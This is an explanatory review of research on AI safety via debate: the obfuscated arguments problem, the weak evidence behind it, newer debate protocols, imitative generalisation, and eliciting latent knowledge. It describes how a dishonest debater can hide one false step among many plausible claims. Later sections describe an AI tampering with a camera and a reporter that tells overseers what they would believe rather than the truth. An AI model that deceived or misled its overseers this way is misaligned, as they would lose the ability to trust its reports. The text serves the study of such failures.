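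Such small disagreements about individual claims can add up to a complete disagreement about the conclusion. Suppose an argument depends on 60 independent claims and fails if any is false. If each claim is 99.9% likely, the conclusion is about 94% likely. If each is 96% likely, the conclusion is only about 9% likely. A dishonest debater can therefore reject the conclusion while agreeing that each claim is very probably true. An honest debater facing an obfuscated argument has to say much the same thing.

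The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to decide in favour of the honest debater at a leaf, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable. The group's scoring rule for probabilities shows how such a threshold can arise. If the honest debater gives a claim 99.9% and the dishonest debater gives it 96%, the honest debater gains only about 0.04 points on the opponent when the claim is true and loses about 3.7 when it is false. On average, the honest debater comes out ahead only if the claim is at least 98.9% likely to be true. A judge who knows little physics does rather well to be 95% sure of a correct claim, but would still favour the dishonest debater.

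The other honest tree was for "Three bergs", the puzzle about the floating icebergs. It had more than 20 nodes, and only one branch had reached a leaf. The debater who built it hadn't thought hard enough about which Wikipedia passages they could quote, and would probably have lost if the judge had ruled on node 9. To repair that part, they would have had to go back and discuss all the forces on the iceberg, including gravity and the upward push of the water and of the air. In the forum post about the same puzzle, neorich overlooked the push of the air.

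By definition, the only difference between an honest argument and an obfuscated one is that every step of the honest one is correct. But a correct step can still lose if the honest debater hasn't found a good way to support it, so a judge who sees a step fail can't be sure that it came from a dishonest argument.

### Possible giveaways

Barnes and Christiano considered two features that might distinguish obfuscated arguments from honest ones. One is that obfuscated arguments are long, complicated and conjunctive, meaning that they fail if any one of many parts fails. But they argue that honest arguments can be like this too, as the partial trees show. A judge who distrusted every argument of this type would reject the honest case for "Switch" as well as the dishonest argument.

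This reply is less convincing when the honest debater has several independent arguments for the same answer. If each of three independent arguments has a 74% chance of being sound, there is about a 98% chance that at least one is. An honest debater who can build a case this way doesn't need every step to be right, but they first have to find the separate arguments and persuade the judge that they are independent.

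The other possible giveaway is that an obfuscated argument isn't why the debater, or anyone else, would come to believe the conclusion. A judge might expect an honest debater to explain how they worked out the answer. Barnes and Christiano reply that this is often impossible, because experts use tricks and intuitions that a layperson has no reason to trust. In a debate, experts have to justify these shortcuts or make the whole argument without them, and either way the judge sees something quite different from the expert's own reasoning.

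The iceberg puzzle shows how this happens. Someone who understands floating objects may be convinced by the book's picture alone, which is of popping the bubble at the top of the ice. That didn't satisfy neorich, who asked the forum to explain in words, without statements such as "imagine this". An expert who does so has to talk about weights, volumes and densities, and leaves out the simple picture that convinced them.

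A reader of the December report suggested debating the suspicion itself, with the honest debater arguing that the opponent's case looks built to hide an error. Barnes and Christiano agreed that this was the obvious next step, but they weren't sure it would work. The honest debater's evidence might be that they have solved many physics problems, and that this approach feels messy while another feels cleaner. That may be a good reason for an expert to distrust an argument, but a judge who has never solved such problems can't check it. An obfuscated argument can therefore succeed even if an expert finds it suspicious, as long as the expert can't explain why to the judge.

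Brown-Cohen and colleagues later accepted part of this conclusion, acknowledging that prover-estimator debate can't tell true arguments from false ones when small changes in the probabilities of the sub-claims have a large effect on the argument's conclusion. So an honest debater who relies on such an argument loses, just as a dishonest one does.

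## How strong was the experimental evidence?

The formal logic example proves that a debater can hide one false step among a thousand true ones, but it doesn't show how often a debater can do this with ordinary claims about trains and icebergs, against an opponent who is looking for the mistake. Only real debates can show that, and the group published very little about how its debates turned out.

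### What the group reported

Neither the February nor the December write-up gives the number of debates, a win rate or a margin of error. Barnes and Christiano make several claims about obfuscated arguments, and some have much better support than others:

| Claim | Support in the December report |
|---|---|
| A dishonest debater can build a long argument whose flaw is hard to find | Three argument trees and three examples from free-text debates |
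| An equally able opponent can't find the flaw | The group's own inspection of the trees |
| Honest arguments can look much the same | Two partly built honest trees |
| The tactic works on all the physics questions the group was studying | The authors' judgement ("as far as we can tell") |
| Judges reach the wrong verdict because of it | No verdicts |

The last row shows the most serious gap. An obfuscated argument does harm only if a judge reaches the wrong answer or no answer. Barnes and Christiano think the limits of real debaters "caused serious problems in human debate experiments", but they don't describe a case in which a screened judge read an obfuscated argument and picked the liar. In August 2020, Barnes invited outsiders to try to beat the group's trained honest debaters. The December report doesn't mention how any such contests went.

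Outsiders can't easily fill in the gaps. The report links to separate documents containing the dishonest trees and the free-text examples, but at least one link stopped working and gave a reader a "permission denied" message. Another reader asked whether the group would release its questions, arguments and counter-claims as a dataset, and got no answer in the comments.

In the April 2021 interview with Filan, Barnes said the group had come up with "a bunch of these arguments", looked them over informally, and decided that someone who practised could probably get good at producing them. Barnes didn't think they had established this firmly, or in a way that other people should necessarily believe. Barnes was still pessimistic, and thought the problem made debate significantly less powerful than the group had hoped.

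### Would another expert have found the flaws?

An obvious test would have been to show the arguments to other people who know physics. A reader of the December report, who found the result surprising and wondered whether it was peculiar to physics, asked whether the group had tried this. Barnes and Christiano replied that they hadn't done it systematically and would be excited to see someone run the experiment. They added that models may be able to use obfuscated arguments even if people aren't naturally good at it. If so, a test in which physicists quickly found the flaws in people's arguments would not show that they could do the same with a model's.

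The same reader summarized the finding as saying that one expert can build a flawed argument for a false conclusion, and an equally competent expert can't identify the flawed part. Barnes and Christiano called this a great summary, but the evidence for it comes largely from people inspecting their own group's work. In the water pipe debate, Barnes played both sides. This resembled the real proposal in that two copies of a model would also know the same things. But someone who has just written an argument tends to read it the way they meant it, and has less to gain from breaking it than a real opponent would.

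The strength of the evidence also depends on how expert the debaters were. Barnes described them to Filan as people who "know more physics and have thought more about physics", in contrast to judges who didn't know very much. That difference is enough for an experiment about a knowledge gap between debater and judge, but not enough to show that a flaw is hard to find, because a well-read amateur may miss a mistake that would be obvious to someone who teaches mechanics.

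The three trees are also a small sample, and all are about physics. If the tactic worked on only half of all physics puzzles, it would still succeed on three randomly chosen ones about one time in eight. And the group looked for puzzles that confuse smart people and have no simple, decisive solution, rather than choosing at random. Mistakes are probably easiest to hide in such puzzles.

The free-text examples have a different weakness. Dishonest debaters had so many easier tactics that any win may have had little to do with the obfuscated argument. The structured rules removed most of these tactics, which made the effect of obfuscation easier to see. But they also made debates more vulnerable to obfuscation, because an argument counted as correct if the opponent couldn't show a flaw.

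Barnes later raised another possibility in a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), a post about their new form of debate. The honest debaters in the human experiments may have used the wrong tactics, and could perhaps have built stronger cases by relying more on independent lines of evidence. If so, some of what the group saw was unskilled honest play, and better training might have helped.

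### Why a few examples can still matter

A small sample weakens some conclusions more than others. One dishonest strategy that works reliably is enough to be a problem for debate, even if most liars fail, because training may well find that strategy and reinforce it.

The December report comes fairly close to the precise negative result Barnes and colleagues hoped for in February. It defines the problem and gives a formal example, but it doesn't establish which everyday questions the problem affects. It doesn't meet their other standard, a dishonest strategy that reliably wins on a single question, because it gives no question on which the dishonest side won repeatedly.

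Part of the case doesn't depend on experiments. The example of the 617-digit number shows that people can know a conclusion is false without being able to find the false step. The weaknesses in the experimental evidence affect only the newer claim that a dishonest debater can "frequently" create this situation in ordinary language, and they make it hard to know how far to trust the word "frequently".

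The main reason to expect the tactic to work outside physics is that nothing in the recipe for building these arguments is specific to physics. The recipe does require enough sub-claims that the honest debater can't judge, and whether these exist depends on how the debater learned the answer. It should work well against someone who knows only from the bank balance that a company lost money, since that person may have no idea which region was to blame. It should work badly against an accountant who reached the same conclusion by adding up the figures for every shop, since the accountant would spot a false claim about any of them.

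By 2025, Barnes had become less sure of the recipe and wrote that it was "definitely plausible" that the recipe doesn't work for arbitrary claims. It might fail under fairly weak assumptions about the structure of the debaters' knowledge, which Barnes counted among the reasons to hope that obfuscated arguments rarely come up in practice. This view was considerably less confident than the judgement of December 2020, but Barnes was only describing a possibility and had no new experiments to report.

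### Two responses in January 2021

Rohin Shah, who worked at DeepMind, covered the December report in the Alignment Newsletter's *Complex and subtly incorrect arguments as an obstacle to debate*. Shah wrote in the summary that the group had given several examples of the problem arising in practice, which suggested that researchers would have to deal with it. Shah was less certain in the opinion that followed. The problem seemed challenging to Shah and also affected iterated amplification, because a model might split a question in a way that hides an error. But Shah wasn't sure whether to expect it in practice, and thought researchers should be able to handle it with whatever they use to make models robust. Shah also felt "very confused" about how the two problems interact and wanted to see more work.

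A commenter on the December report asked Shah how robustness techniques might help. One common technique is to find inputs that make a model fail and train the model on them. That could work for physics puzzles, where the experimenters know the right answer and can tell when a debate has gone wrong. It is harder to see how it would work on the questions debate is meant for, because a supervisor who can't tell an obfuscated argument from a sound one doesn't know which debates to count as failures.

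Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, responded at greater length about three weeks after the report came out. He had become more enthusiastic about debate, thought it was probably the most exciting approach in the field, and was not too discouraged by the new result.

Ngo's first reason was that the puzzles were too hard to show much. They are meant to be counterintuitive and sometimes confuse people with doctorates in physics. Even people who can solve a puzzle one way often can't evaluate a different solution. So it isn't very surprising that someone can write a confusing argument about them, and this is little evidence about subjects that both debaters know thoroughly. Ngo pointed out that top physicists had not yet examined the transcripts, and thought that experts might be able to refute the misleading arguments after only a few weeks of practice on such puzzles.

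This is a fair criticism of the evidence, and the missing test with outside experts would have answered it. But Ngo's explanation of why the puzzles are confusing is also close to a description of the obfuscated arguments problem. If experts can solve a puzzle in their own way but can't judge other approaches, a dishonest debater can choose one of those. With more practice, there should be fewer approaches that experts can't judge, but nobody knows how many would remain.

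Ngo also thought that debate might become much more powerful if debaters could make predictions and test them. In Ngo's rough summary of intellectual history, people debated for thousands of years and learned little outside mathematics, then made rapid progress once they also relied on predictions. The group had deliberately excluded this kind of evidence, for example by rejecting the slinky question. For "Switch", a test with a toy train on a track might show the answer in a minute, however many plausible claims the dishonest debater made about forces. Predictions would help less with a question such as which economic policy to adopt, because the results may take years to appear.

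Ngo also objected that the group's goal was unrealistic. Barnes and Christiano wanted a method that could draw out all of a model's knowledge, but people have plenty of knowledge that they can't put into words even when they are trying to help. A method that reliably reached part of a model's knowledge would still be useful, and it might be enough for safety if that part included whatever would reveal a coming catastrophe. Researchers already knew that debate fails on some problems, such as breaking certain cryptographic functions. Ngo thought the open question was how many of the problems people care about are ones where debate fails. The group's experiments can't answer this because they covered only a few questions from one subject.

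### Later studies used easier arguments

Later studies of debate with human judges were larger and more carefully measured, but most used a different kind of task. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), language models debated questions about a text that the judges couldn't see. The debaters could show judges quotes that a tool had checked against the text. Human and model judges both answered more accurately after a debate than after hearing from a single expert.

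*Empirical Progress on Debate* explains why researchers use this sort of task. They want to know whether a supervision method can raise a non-expert to expert level, but it is hard to design tests of this that others can repeat. Questions about a short story of 5,000 words or more are a convenient substitute because anyone who has read the story can check the answer.

This makes it much easier for an honest debater to find the flaw in a false argument. If a dishonest debater says that a character died in a fire, the opponent can quote a later scene in which the character eats breakfast. The judge can easily understand the quote, and the tool guarantees that it is real. Questions such as why a character lied are harder, because the answer may depend on many small clues. But the researchers in these studies measured how accurately judges answered, and did not try to construct arguments whose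 flaw the honest debater couldn't find, so their good results are only weak evidence about whether obfuscated arguments would defeat debate.

### What a better experiment would need

Barnes and two researchers at UK AISI, Geoffrey Irving and Jacob Pfau, discussed the design of future experiments in the comments on the 2025 post. Irving wrote that studies since the original paper had been "too underpowered in various ways to detect the problem", so researchers had not done enough empirical work on its details. He hoped to see more experiments with human participants and more datasets designed to probe obfuscated arguments.

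Barnes wanted judges who are better informed, well trained and deeply engaged in the debate. Barnes also wanted researchers to test whether debate produces the right answer with very high reliability, instead of whether it beats a baseline by a statistically significant margin. Testing for a significant margin takes a large number of debates, so each one has to be quick and shallow. For example, distinguishing an accuracy of 65% from one of 60% takes roughly 3,000 judgements, which would mean 3,000 hours of judging if a careful judge spent an hour on each. Researchers without that much judging time will probably choose questions that judges can answer quickly, and an argument with hundreds of steps won't fit into such a debate.

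Irving agreed. He said he had told Pfau a few weeks earlier that this high standard distinguished Barnes's experiments from some of the later ones.

When the standard is high, researchers can reject a set of rules quickly but need longer to show that the rules work. An honest debater would have to win 29 debates in a row before researchers could rule out a true win rate of 90% or lower at the usual 5% significance level. Even then, the result would apply only to the dishonest debaters who took part, so they would need the time and motivation to become good at obfuscation.

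Pfau suggested a new kind of question: whether a particular textbook uses theorem Y to prove theorem X. The debaters can see the textbook's proof, but the judge can't. A dishonest debater can offer a different proof that is also correct but uses unusual techniques, so the judge can't settle the question just by checking whether a proof is correct. The honest debater has to argue about which proof is more natural or clear, which requires what Pfau called "research taste".

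Experts in the physics debates had similar trouble justifying their intuitions, but the experimenters could look up the right answer in the book. Brown-Cohen and Irving had proved that an honest debater can make a robust case when there are enough independent pieces of evidence, and Pfau wanted to know how often such cases exist. Pfau wrote that it was unclear what independent evidence would look like for questions like these.

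## What can debate still verify if the problem is real?

Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can still trust an argument in a debate, but only if someone choosing random paths through it would have a reasonable chance of finding a flaw. The argument must therefore be either small enough that random checks would find even a single mistake, or robust, meaning that its conclusion is false only if many of its steps are wrong.

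Suppose a library's catalogue lists a million books, and someone claims that every entry is correct. A single wrong entry makes the claim false, but having a 95% chance of finding it takes 950,000 random checks. Now suppose the claim is that most of the books are in English, because the catalogue lists 800,000 of them as English. If this is false, at least 300,000 of those entries must be wrong, so checking ten of the 800,000 at random gives about a 99% chance of finding an error. Ten checks would work just as well in a library a thousand times larger with the same proportion of books listed as English.

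Barnes and Christiano thought debate might still verify arguments too large for an unaided person to understand, as long as the arguments were small compared with the computation used in training. This might work because training can include a huge number of debates, each checking a different part of the argument. But Barnes and Christiano believed that many important decisions can't be justified by arguments that are small or robust enough.

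### From PSPACE and NEXP to MA

In the original proofs, debate could settle any problem in PSPACE, or in NEXP with cross-examination, but the debaters had unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano wrote that if the debaters can only run for polynomial time, a judge can trust only conclusions in a class called MA.

MA stands for Merlin–Arthur. Merlin gives Arthur a proof, and Arthur, who has limited time but can toss coins, checks it. The proof may be very hard to find, but it must be short enough to write down, and Arthur must be very likely to catch a bad one. The solution to an ordinary sudoku meets these conditions, but the solution to the giant sudoku used to illustrate NEXP is too long for Merlin to write out.

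Debate becomes this weak because an opponent who doesn't know where the flaw is can only pick a branch at random, which the judge could do alone. That leaves one debater presenting an argument and a judge checking it at random, as in a Merlin-Arthur protocol.

The group did not finish proving this. Barnes told Filan that the equivalence is fairly obvious for an argument that fails if any step fails, but less clear when parts of the argument offer alternative routes to the conclusion. Barnes had more or less given up on the proof, which had become "a bit of a headache", and wasn't sure the group had got everything right.

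Barnes and Christiano thought the limit mattered in practice, though they acknowledged that one stated in complexity classes might seem academic. An expert is often justified in being 90% confident of an answer, but can much less often write down, in a reasonable time, an argument that justifies this confidence and that a layperson can verify step by step. A physicist can solve the streetcar puzzle in a sentence, but the group's honest argument for a lay judge reached about 30 nodes and was still less than half finished.

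Debate can still work when the honest debater has to give a long argument. But Barnes and Christiano expected it to struggle when an expert's concepts lead quickly to the answer but don't help find the flaw in an opponent's argument, because the opponent has organised it differently. The honest debater then has to defend their own long argument, and the judge may not believe that the opponent could have found any mistake in it, even if the opponent could have.

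If the only difficulty is convincing the judge, better rules might help. A mathematician can often tell quickly whether a step in a proof is right, even if explaining why to a layperson would take many pages. In a 2025 comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Barnes hoped for a way to recognise debates in which both sides would know immediately which branch contained a flaw. Judges could then trust some long, fragile arguments. Barnes did not propose rules that would do this.

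### Knowledge that comes from experience

Barnes and Christiano hypothesised that there are broadly two ways to know something. One is to reason step by step, as in a proof or a calculation. The other is to find patterns in data, as when someone learns to recognise a kind of bird by seeing hundreds of them. Debate is designed to check step-by-step reasoning.

Barnes gave Filan an example of knowledge that debate handles badly. One debater wants to solve a physics problem using conservation of energy, and the other wants to work out all the forces. The first prefers energy because it has worked better on the many problems they have tried, but they have no logical argument that it is the better approach. The second replies that forces have worked better in their experience. A judge who has never solved such a problem can't tell who is right.

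In principle, the debaters could settle this by recursion. The first debater might claim that the energy approach gave the right answer in 80% of a million past problems, and give a separate success rate for each half. The opponent would choose the half with the wrong rate, and after 20 such halvings the judge would have a single problem to check. But to choose correctly each time, an honest opponent would have to know the true rate for every group of problems. Barnes thought it "completely unreasonable" to expect this, because an efficient learner keeps the rule of thumb and discards the record of how well the rule worked on each example. The opponent is then in the same position as the debater who knew that a total was too high but couldn't tell which half contained the overcount.

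Barnes thought models might explain their reasoning better than people do. People may discard their reasoning because they have rarely needed to keep it, whereas debate rewards a model for reasoning in ways it can explain. This could make a model's reasoning easier to follow, but it wouldn't help the model recall a million examples it had forgotten.

Christiano's example of unsupervised translation is harder still. A model might learn to translate between two languages from separate collections of text, without seeing a translation. Its evidence for what a sentence means may be scattered across millions of other sentences. In 2025 Barnes cited this as a counterexample to the hope that debaters can usually find a compact, robust argument for anything they know, but added that such cases might be rare. Lying about a translation may also be difficult. A commenter on *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated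 Arguments* suspected that a false translation would soon contradict itself.

Barnes and Christiano saw two ways to supervise models whose decisions depend on arguments that debate can't verify. Researchers could look for a restricted class of arguments in which debaters reliably find the flaws, or for a way to trust what a model has learned from data without defending it in every debate. Imitative generalisation aims to do the second.

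### Writing the whole argument down first

A reader of the December report suggested that, before the debate, each side write out its full argument in language the judge can understand, then read the other side's. The debaters could then quote short passages from each other's texts. The honest debater would quote a contradiction or an unsupported statement, and the dishonest debater would have to reply with the sentences that supported it.

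Writing out the whole argument prevents obfuscation because a dishonest debater can no longer leave the difficult steps for later. The opponent can check the finished text line by line until they find the one that fails. Barnes agreed that the proposal works and said it was close to how debate would probably run in practice. But the debaters must be able to write down the whole argument, so this method can't verify anything beyond MA either. The group had hoped that a debate could stay short even when the full argument was exponentially long.

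If there is enough computing power to check every step, elaborate debate rules may not be needed. Barnes and Christiano pointed out that both debaters could write out their proofs in full, and a model trained to imitate a human judge could check them for flaws.

Doubly-efficient debate, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed in 2023, is a formal version of writing everything down. One debater writes out every step, the other points to a step that is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. "Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments" illustrates this with a review of research on whether caffeine helps college students learn. The review may include only randomised trials that have no clear flaws and measured final exam results after at least six weeks. Checking the whole review could take a person hundreds of judgements, but if the opponent objects to the inclusion of one study,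 the judge needs to check only that study. The honest debater needs only slightly more computing power than the review takes, even if the dishonest debater has far more.

A person must still be able to judge each step. A model that uses a shortcut learned in training may answer in very few steps, while a version that a person could judge could take about as many steps as there are items in the training data. Recursion would shorten the text, but it would also let dishonest debaters obfuscate again.

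The same post explores a way to keep recursion by testing whether a debater could know what they claim. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that a huge number has no factors in any of a thousand ranges. The honest debater multiplies two large primes to make a similar number, and asks a fresh copy of the opponent about its factors. If the copy answers falsely, the honest debater can prove the answer false, because they chose the factors. But the copy must not be able to tell the test from the real question, and for some problems making such a test is infeasible. A reader objected that the copy could just answer "I don't know". One of the post's authors replied that this would count against the opponent only if the two problems were known to be about equally hard, and that they didn't know how to make this precise in a useful way.

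### Why iterated amplification may have the same problem

Iterated amplification also relies on splitting a question into parts, though it has no opponent who could miss a flaw. In reply to another reader, Barnes briefly argued that it suffers from the same problem. The equivalent of an obfuscated argument is a set of sub-questions that includes some the model can't answer. For example, a model might know from the bank balance that a company lost money, but not whether its European business did. If the model splits the question by region, it replaces a question it can answer with several it can't, and it may combine wrong answers into a wrong conclusion. A supervisor can't always tell this from a good split without going through the entire tree of sub-questions.

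This mattered to Barnes and Christiano because they mostly didn't expect anyone to train AI systems by debate. Barnes told Filan that they expected to use something more like amplification, which had "basically the same set of limitations". If a dishonest debater can win or force a draw, amplification should be able to go wrong in a corresponding way.

The argument shows that this failure is possible, but not that it is likely. Amplification trains a model to imitate a person who is trying to answer the question, so it doesn't reward the model for choosing confusing sub-questions the way debate can reward a liar. Barnes planned to publish a longer version, but a reader who later looked for it couldn't find it.

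### Newer rules and a proven limit

Prover-estimator debate puts the burden of finding an error on the debater who makes the argument. The prover splits a claim into sub-claims, and the estimator says how likely each is to be true. The prover then has to pick a probability that is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. Suppose one of a dishonest prover's ten sub-claims is false and neither side knows which. The estimator can give each a 90% chance of being true. Whichever one the prover picks is probably true, so the estimate is only 10 percentage points too low, and the prover gains little by challenging it. But an estimator can doubt an honest argument in the same way, so an honest prover also loses unless the argument is stable, meaning that small changes in these probabilities don't affect its conclusion. For mathematical proofs, which depend on every step, Brown-Cohen and colleagues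 suggest that future rules could have a computer check the proof. The 2025 version of their paper defined stability in a way that led to an error in the main theorem. Three new co-authors found the error and fixed it for the July 2026 version.

Barnes was impressed by the mathematics but did not think it should be "a substantial update" about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. The problem described in the December 2020 report was how to tell certain honest arguments from obfuscated ones, and rules that reject both don't solve it. Barnes didn't think the new rules solved the report's own examples, and pointed out that they exclude any argument in which small errors can add up. Unlike the group's 2020 rules, the new rules do make obfuscation a losing strategy on average. How useful they are depends on how many questions have stable arguments, which Brown-Cohen and Irving left open.

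Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, found simpler rules for the same class of arguments. Suppose a debater claims that a majority of the 99 papers on a subject, 66 of them, support some conclusion. If there is really no majority, the debater must be wrong about at least 17 of the 66, so an opponent who picks one at random has about a one in four chance of finding an error. If the debater claims only 50 supporting papers, the opponent wins by pointing out that a single error could overturn the majority. With five levels of such claims, the full tree has about 9.5 billion leaves, but around 3,000 debates give a 95% chance of catching a false answer. This guarantee applies to every individual question, whereas the one for prover-estimator debate is an average over many. Li and colleagues also proved that no rules can do substantially better if they use human judgement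 only as a source of answers to questions. Barnes and Christiano's 2020 conclusion that an argument must be small or robust has now been proved in this setting.

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, examined what a developer would have to show before relying on debate. They set out the argument that a hypothetical AI system doing research inside an AI company is safe, including the parts that nobody can yet support. One part is the claim that a debate gives nearly the same answer as exploring every branch of the debated argument, and they called obfuscated arguments the "primary failure mode" for this claim. They were optimistic that prover-estimator debate could avoid the problem, but said researchers still needed to find out whether obfuscated arguments arise in practice as predicted. They listed as a separate difficulty that even exploring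 every branch would not help if a system knows something only from having seen many examples. They thought this might be especially common in AI research, where it can be hard to defend a research plan step by step.

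## Did the finding lead to the work on eliciting latent knowledge?

At the end of 2020, Barnes and Christiano thought that machine learning experiments or theory would probably help more with the next step than further debates between people. They wanted to know when supervisors could trust what a model had learned from data, and they couldn't learn much about that from human debaters. A year later, Christiano and two co-authors published a theoretical report on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of getting a trained model to report what it knows rather than what a person would believe.

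The obfuscated arguments problem led Barnes to stop working on debate, but it may not have led to ELK, even though the order of events suggests it did. Christiano was writing about the ideas behind ELK before December 2020, and the ELK report would make sense even if nobody had ever built an obfuscated argument.

### What the two researchers did in 2021

In April 2021, Barnes was still at OpenAI but no longer worked on debate. In an interview with Filan that month, Barnes said the group had been "sufficiently convinced that this is a limitation that we're going to move on", although the evidence wasn't solid.

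Christiano left OpenAI at the end of January 2021, less than six weeks after the December report came out, and founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit where he was at first the only researcher. In *AMA*, an online question-and-answer session that began on 30 April, he said he had left largely to work on more conceptual and theoretical questions. He had generally expected to return to such work, and would probably have done so earlier if Irving's departure hadn't left him managing the alignment team. Many of the people he used to talk with at OpenAI had also left.

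None of these reasons involves the debate experiments, but that is only weak evidence that the experiments didn't matter, since people explaining why they left a job don't usually discuss their research results.

### Imitative generalisation

The December report mentioned one approach the researchers were already considering, which they later called imitative generalisation. Christiano had described it in *Learning the prior*, posted on 5 July 2020.

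Imitative generalisation was meant to fill a gap in debate, which has no practical way to check rules of thumb learned from many examples. It goes through the data once and produces something people can consult. Later debates can end in either a step of reasoning or a rule learned from the data.

Barnes explained it to Filan with an example about photographs of dogs. Suppose some workers have to label the breeds in a new set of photographs, given a training set with the correct labels. They know what dogs are but nothing about breeds, and there are no books on the subject. Every husky in the training photographs is standing on snow. A neural network trained in the usual way might learn to label any picture with a lot of white in it as a husky, and fail to recognise a husky on grass.

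Imitative generalisation would work as follows:

1. Propose a set of written instructions for telling breeds apart.
2. Ask people how plausible the instructions are, given what they know about animals.
3. Have people label the training photographs by following the instructions, and compare their labels with the correct ones.
4. Repeat this with many sets of instructions, and keep the set that scores best on plausibility and accuracy combined.
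5. Have people use that set to label new photographs.
6. Train a model to imitate those people, so that it can label the rest.

The descriptions "a husky is a big, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf" and "a picture with snow in it shows a husky" fit the training photographs equally well. People find the first much more plausible, so it is selected, and they can then use it to recognise a husky on grass. People have already made the risky generalisation from snow to grass, using their own sense of what a breed of dog is, so the model in step 6 learns from labels for the same kind of photographs it will later have to label.

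In mathematical terms, the search looks for the instructions z with the highest value of

ln P(z) + the sum of ln P(y | x, z) over all training photographs.

P(z) is how likely people think the instructions z are to be right before they see the data. P(y | x, z) is the probability that someone following those instructions assigns to the correct label y for photograph x.

The plausibility of the instructions counts only once, while every photograph adds to the score for accuracy. Suppose people give the description of the dog a 1 in 100 chance of being right and the snow rule a 1 in a million chance. Snow is easier to spot, so people using the snow rule give the correct label a probability of 99%, compared with 95% when they use the description. The description scores higher overall with 100 husky photographs, but the snow rule scores higher with more than about 220. Human judgement can therefore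 rule out a foolish instruction that fits the data about as well as a sensible one, but not necessarily one that fits better.

Barnes didn't think the group had a version that would work. For a harder subject than dogs, the instructions might be far too long for anyone to read. Barnes's example was AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Its knowledge would be extremely inefficient to write out as text. People would need help from debate or amplification to judge such a text. If its plausibility depended on thousands of details, obfuscated arguments could become a problem again.

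The instructions could also be simply "copy the answer of this large neural network". This would score very well on the training photographs, but nobody would know how the network would behave on new ones. One possible remedy was to search for a network together with notes on what each part of it detects. People would mislabel dogs if they relied on a note that labeled a boat detector as an ear detector, and they would find it implausible if the notes showed that the husky detector depended only on a snow detector. Barnes thought this came close to the hard problems of interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks.

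### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the wider problem with an imaginary building called the SmartVault. An AI system controls the building's many moving parts to protect a diamond. The owner can watch the room through a camera but can't follow the complicated sequences of actions the system might take.

The system's predictor takes a sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show. People rate the predicted videos, and the system chooses actions that lead to a video they like. This works well if the video shows a robber falling through a trapdoor. But the system could replace the diamond with a fake, or tamper with the camera so that it always shows a diamond. People would rate those videos just as highly.

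To predict what a camera will show after someone has tampered with it, the predictor has to account for the tampering, so the information the owner needs is somewhere in its calculations. Christiano and his co-authors want to train a reporter, an extra part of the network that uses those calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People can train it on simple cases where they are sure of the answer, but they need it to answer honestly in cases they can't follow.

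Training might produce either of two reporters:

- **The direct translator** converts the predictor's knowledge into human terms. For example, the predictor might keep track of what is at every point in space, while a person thinks of the diamond as being in the vault, in a robber's bag or out of the country. The translator finds the diamond's position and gives the matching description.
- **The human simulator** looks at the predicted video and works out what a person watching it would say.

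The translator and the simulator both give the right answer in every simple case, so their training scores are the same. Once the tampering is good enough to fool a person, the translator reports that the diamond is gone and the simulator reports that it is safe. If people mislabelled some of the simple cases, training would favour the simulator, because the simulator would reproduce their mistakes.

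Barnes and Christiano had described much the same danger a year earlier. They wrote that when nobody knows the right answer, almost any reward system is likely to favour answers that sound plausible to human supervisors over what the model believes.

### From debate to ontology mismatch

Christiano and colleagues look for a solution by playing a game. A "builder" proposes a way to train the reporter, and a "breaker" describes a situation in which that training would produce a bad reporter. A single plausible failure is enough to reject the proposal, even if it is unlikely. The debate group had tested its rules in a similar way, but here an imagined model replaces the human liar, and a round can take place entirely on paper.

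The builder first suggests having a person operate the vault and try to fool other people. The operator then labels the results, because they know what they did. Suppose the camera software has 100 weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator considers weaknesses 7, 9 and 42 and uses number 9. An observer checks numbers 12, 17 and 90 and concludes that nobody has tampered with the camera. A reporter that imitates the observer gets a wrong answer in training, while one that translates the predictor's knowledge gets it right.

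The breaker replies that a reporter could imitate a more thorough person who checks all 100 weaknesses. This reporter would do well in training but would still miss an attack based on physics that no person understands. For example, the system might corrupt the camera's memory by exploiting an unfamiliar property of its transistors.

At this point the builder brings in debate and iterated amplification. If AI assistants can help people understand transistors better, the operator can also carry out such attacks and label them correctly. A reporter that imitates someone without this help would then fail in training.

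The breaker objects that finding explanations people can follow may take much more computation than training the predictor. Training adjusts a network in whatever way improves its predictions, whether or not anyone can understand the result, while the assistants have to make their explanations understandable. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" compares a future version of AlphaFold with a system that could also explain why a protein folds as it does, which might take far more computation to train. The paper's goal is a solution that needs only slightly more computation than training the unsafe system, because developers might otherwise choose the unsafe one. With so little extra computation, the assistants may not be able to teach people everything the predictor has learned. The reporter can then imitate a well-assisted person and still miss the tampering.

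The builder next suggests imitative generalisation, which searches directly for the understanding of the world that would let people make the best predictions, instead of waiting for them to discover a better one. If the search works as well as ordinary training, people might end up with an understanding as good as the predictor's. They could use it to operate the vault and label the results.

The breaker's answer is ontology mismatch. An ontology here is the set of concepts someone uses to describe the world. The builder hopes that people will learn more about transistors while keeping their ideas of diamonds and robbers, but the description that predicts best may not include diamonds or robbers.

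"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" compares this to aliens who are running our universe as a simulation and hand us the code. We could run the code to predict exactly what any camera will show, but we still wouldn't know which parts of the simulation's memory represent a diamond, or how to tell whether the diamond had left the room. The report suggests that the right correspondence might "click into place" once somebody found it, but gives no general method for checking a proposed correspondence. We would have a model that makes excellent predictions and would again need a reporter to interpret it.

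### Penalising the wrong reporter

Since better training examples don't solve the problem, Christiano and colleagues look for differences in how the two reporters work. Penalising some kinds of calculation might favour the translator even when both reporters give the same answers.

A penalty on complexity might favor the translator when the predictor is small, but it could favor the simulator once the predictor is large enough. The translator needs something like a dictionary, which may keep growing with the predictor, while the simulator needs a complete model of how a person thinks, which doesn't become more complicated. A penalty on computing time has a similar problem, although the authors are more hopeful about it because the translator can reuse work the predictor has already done.

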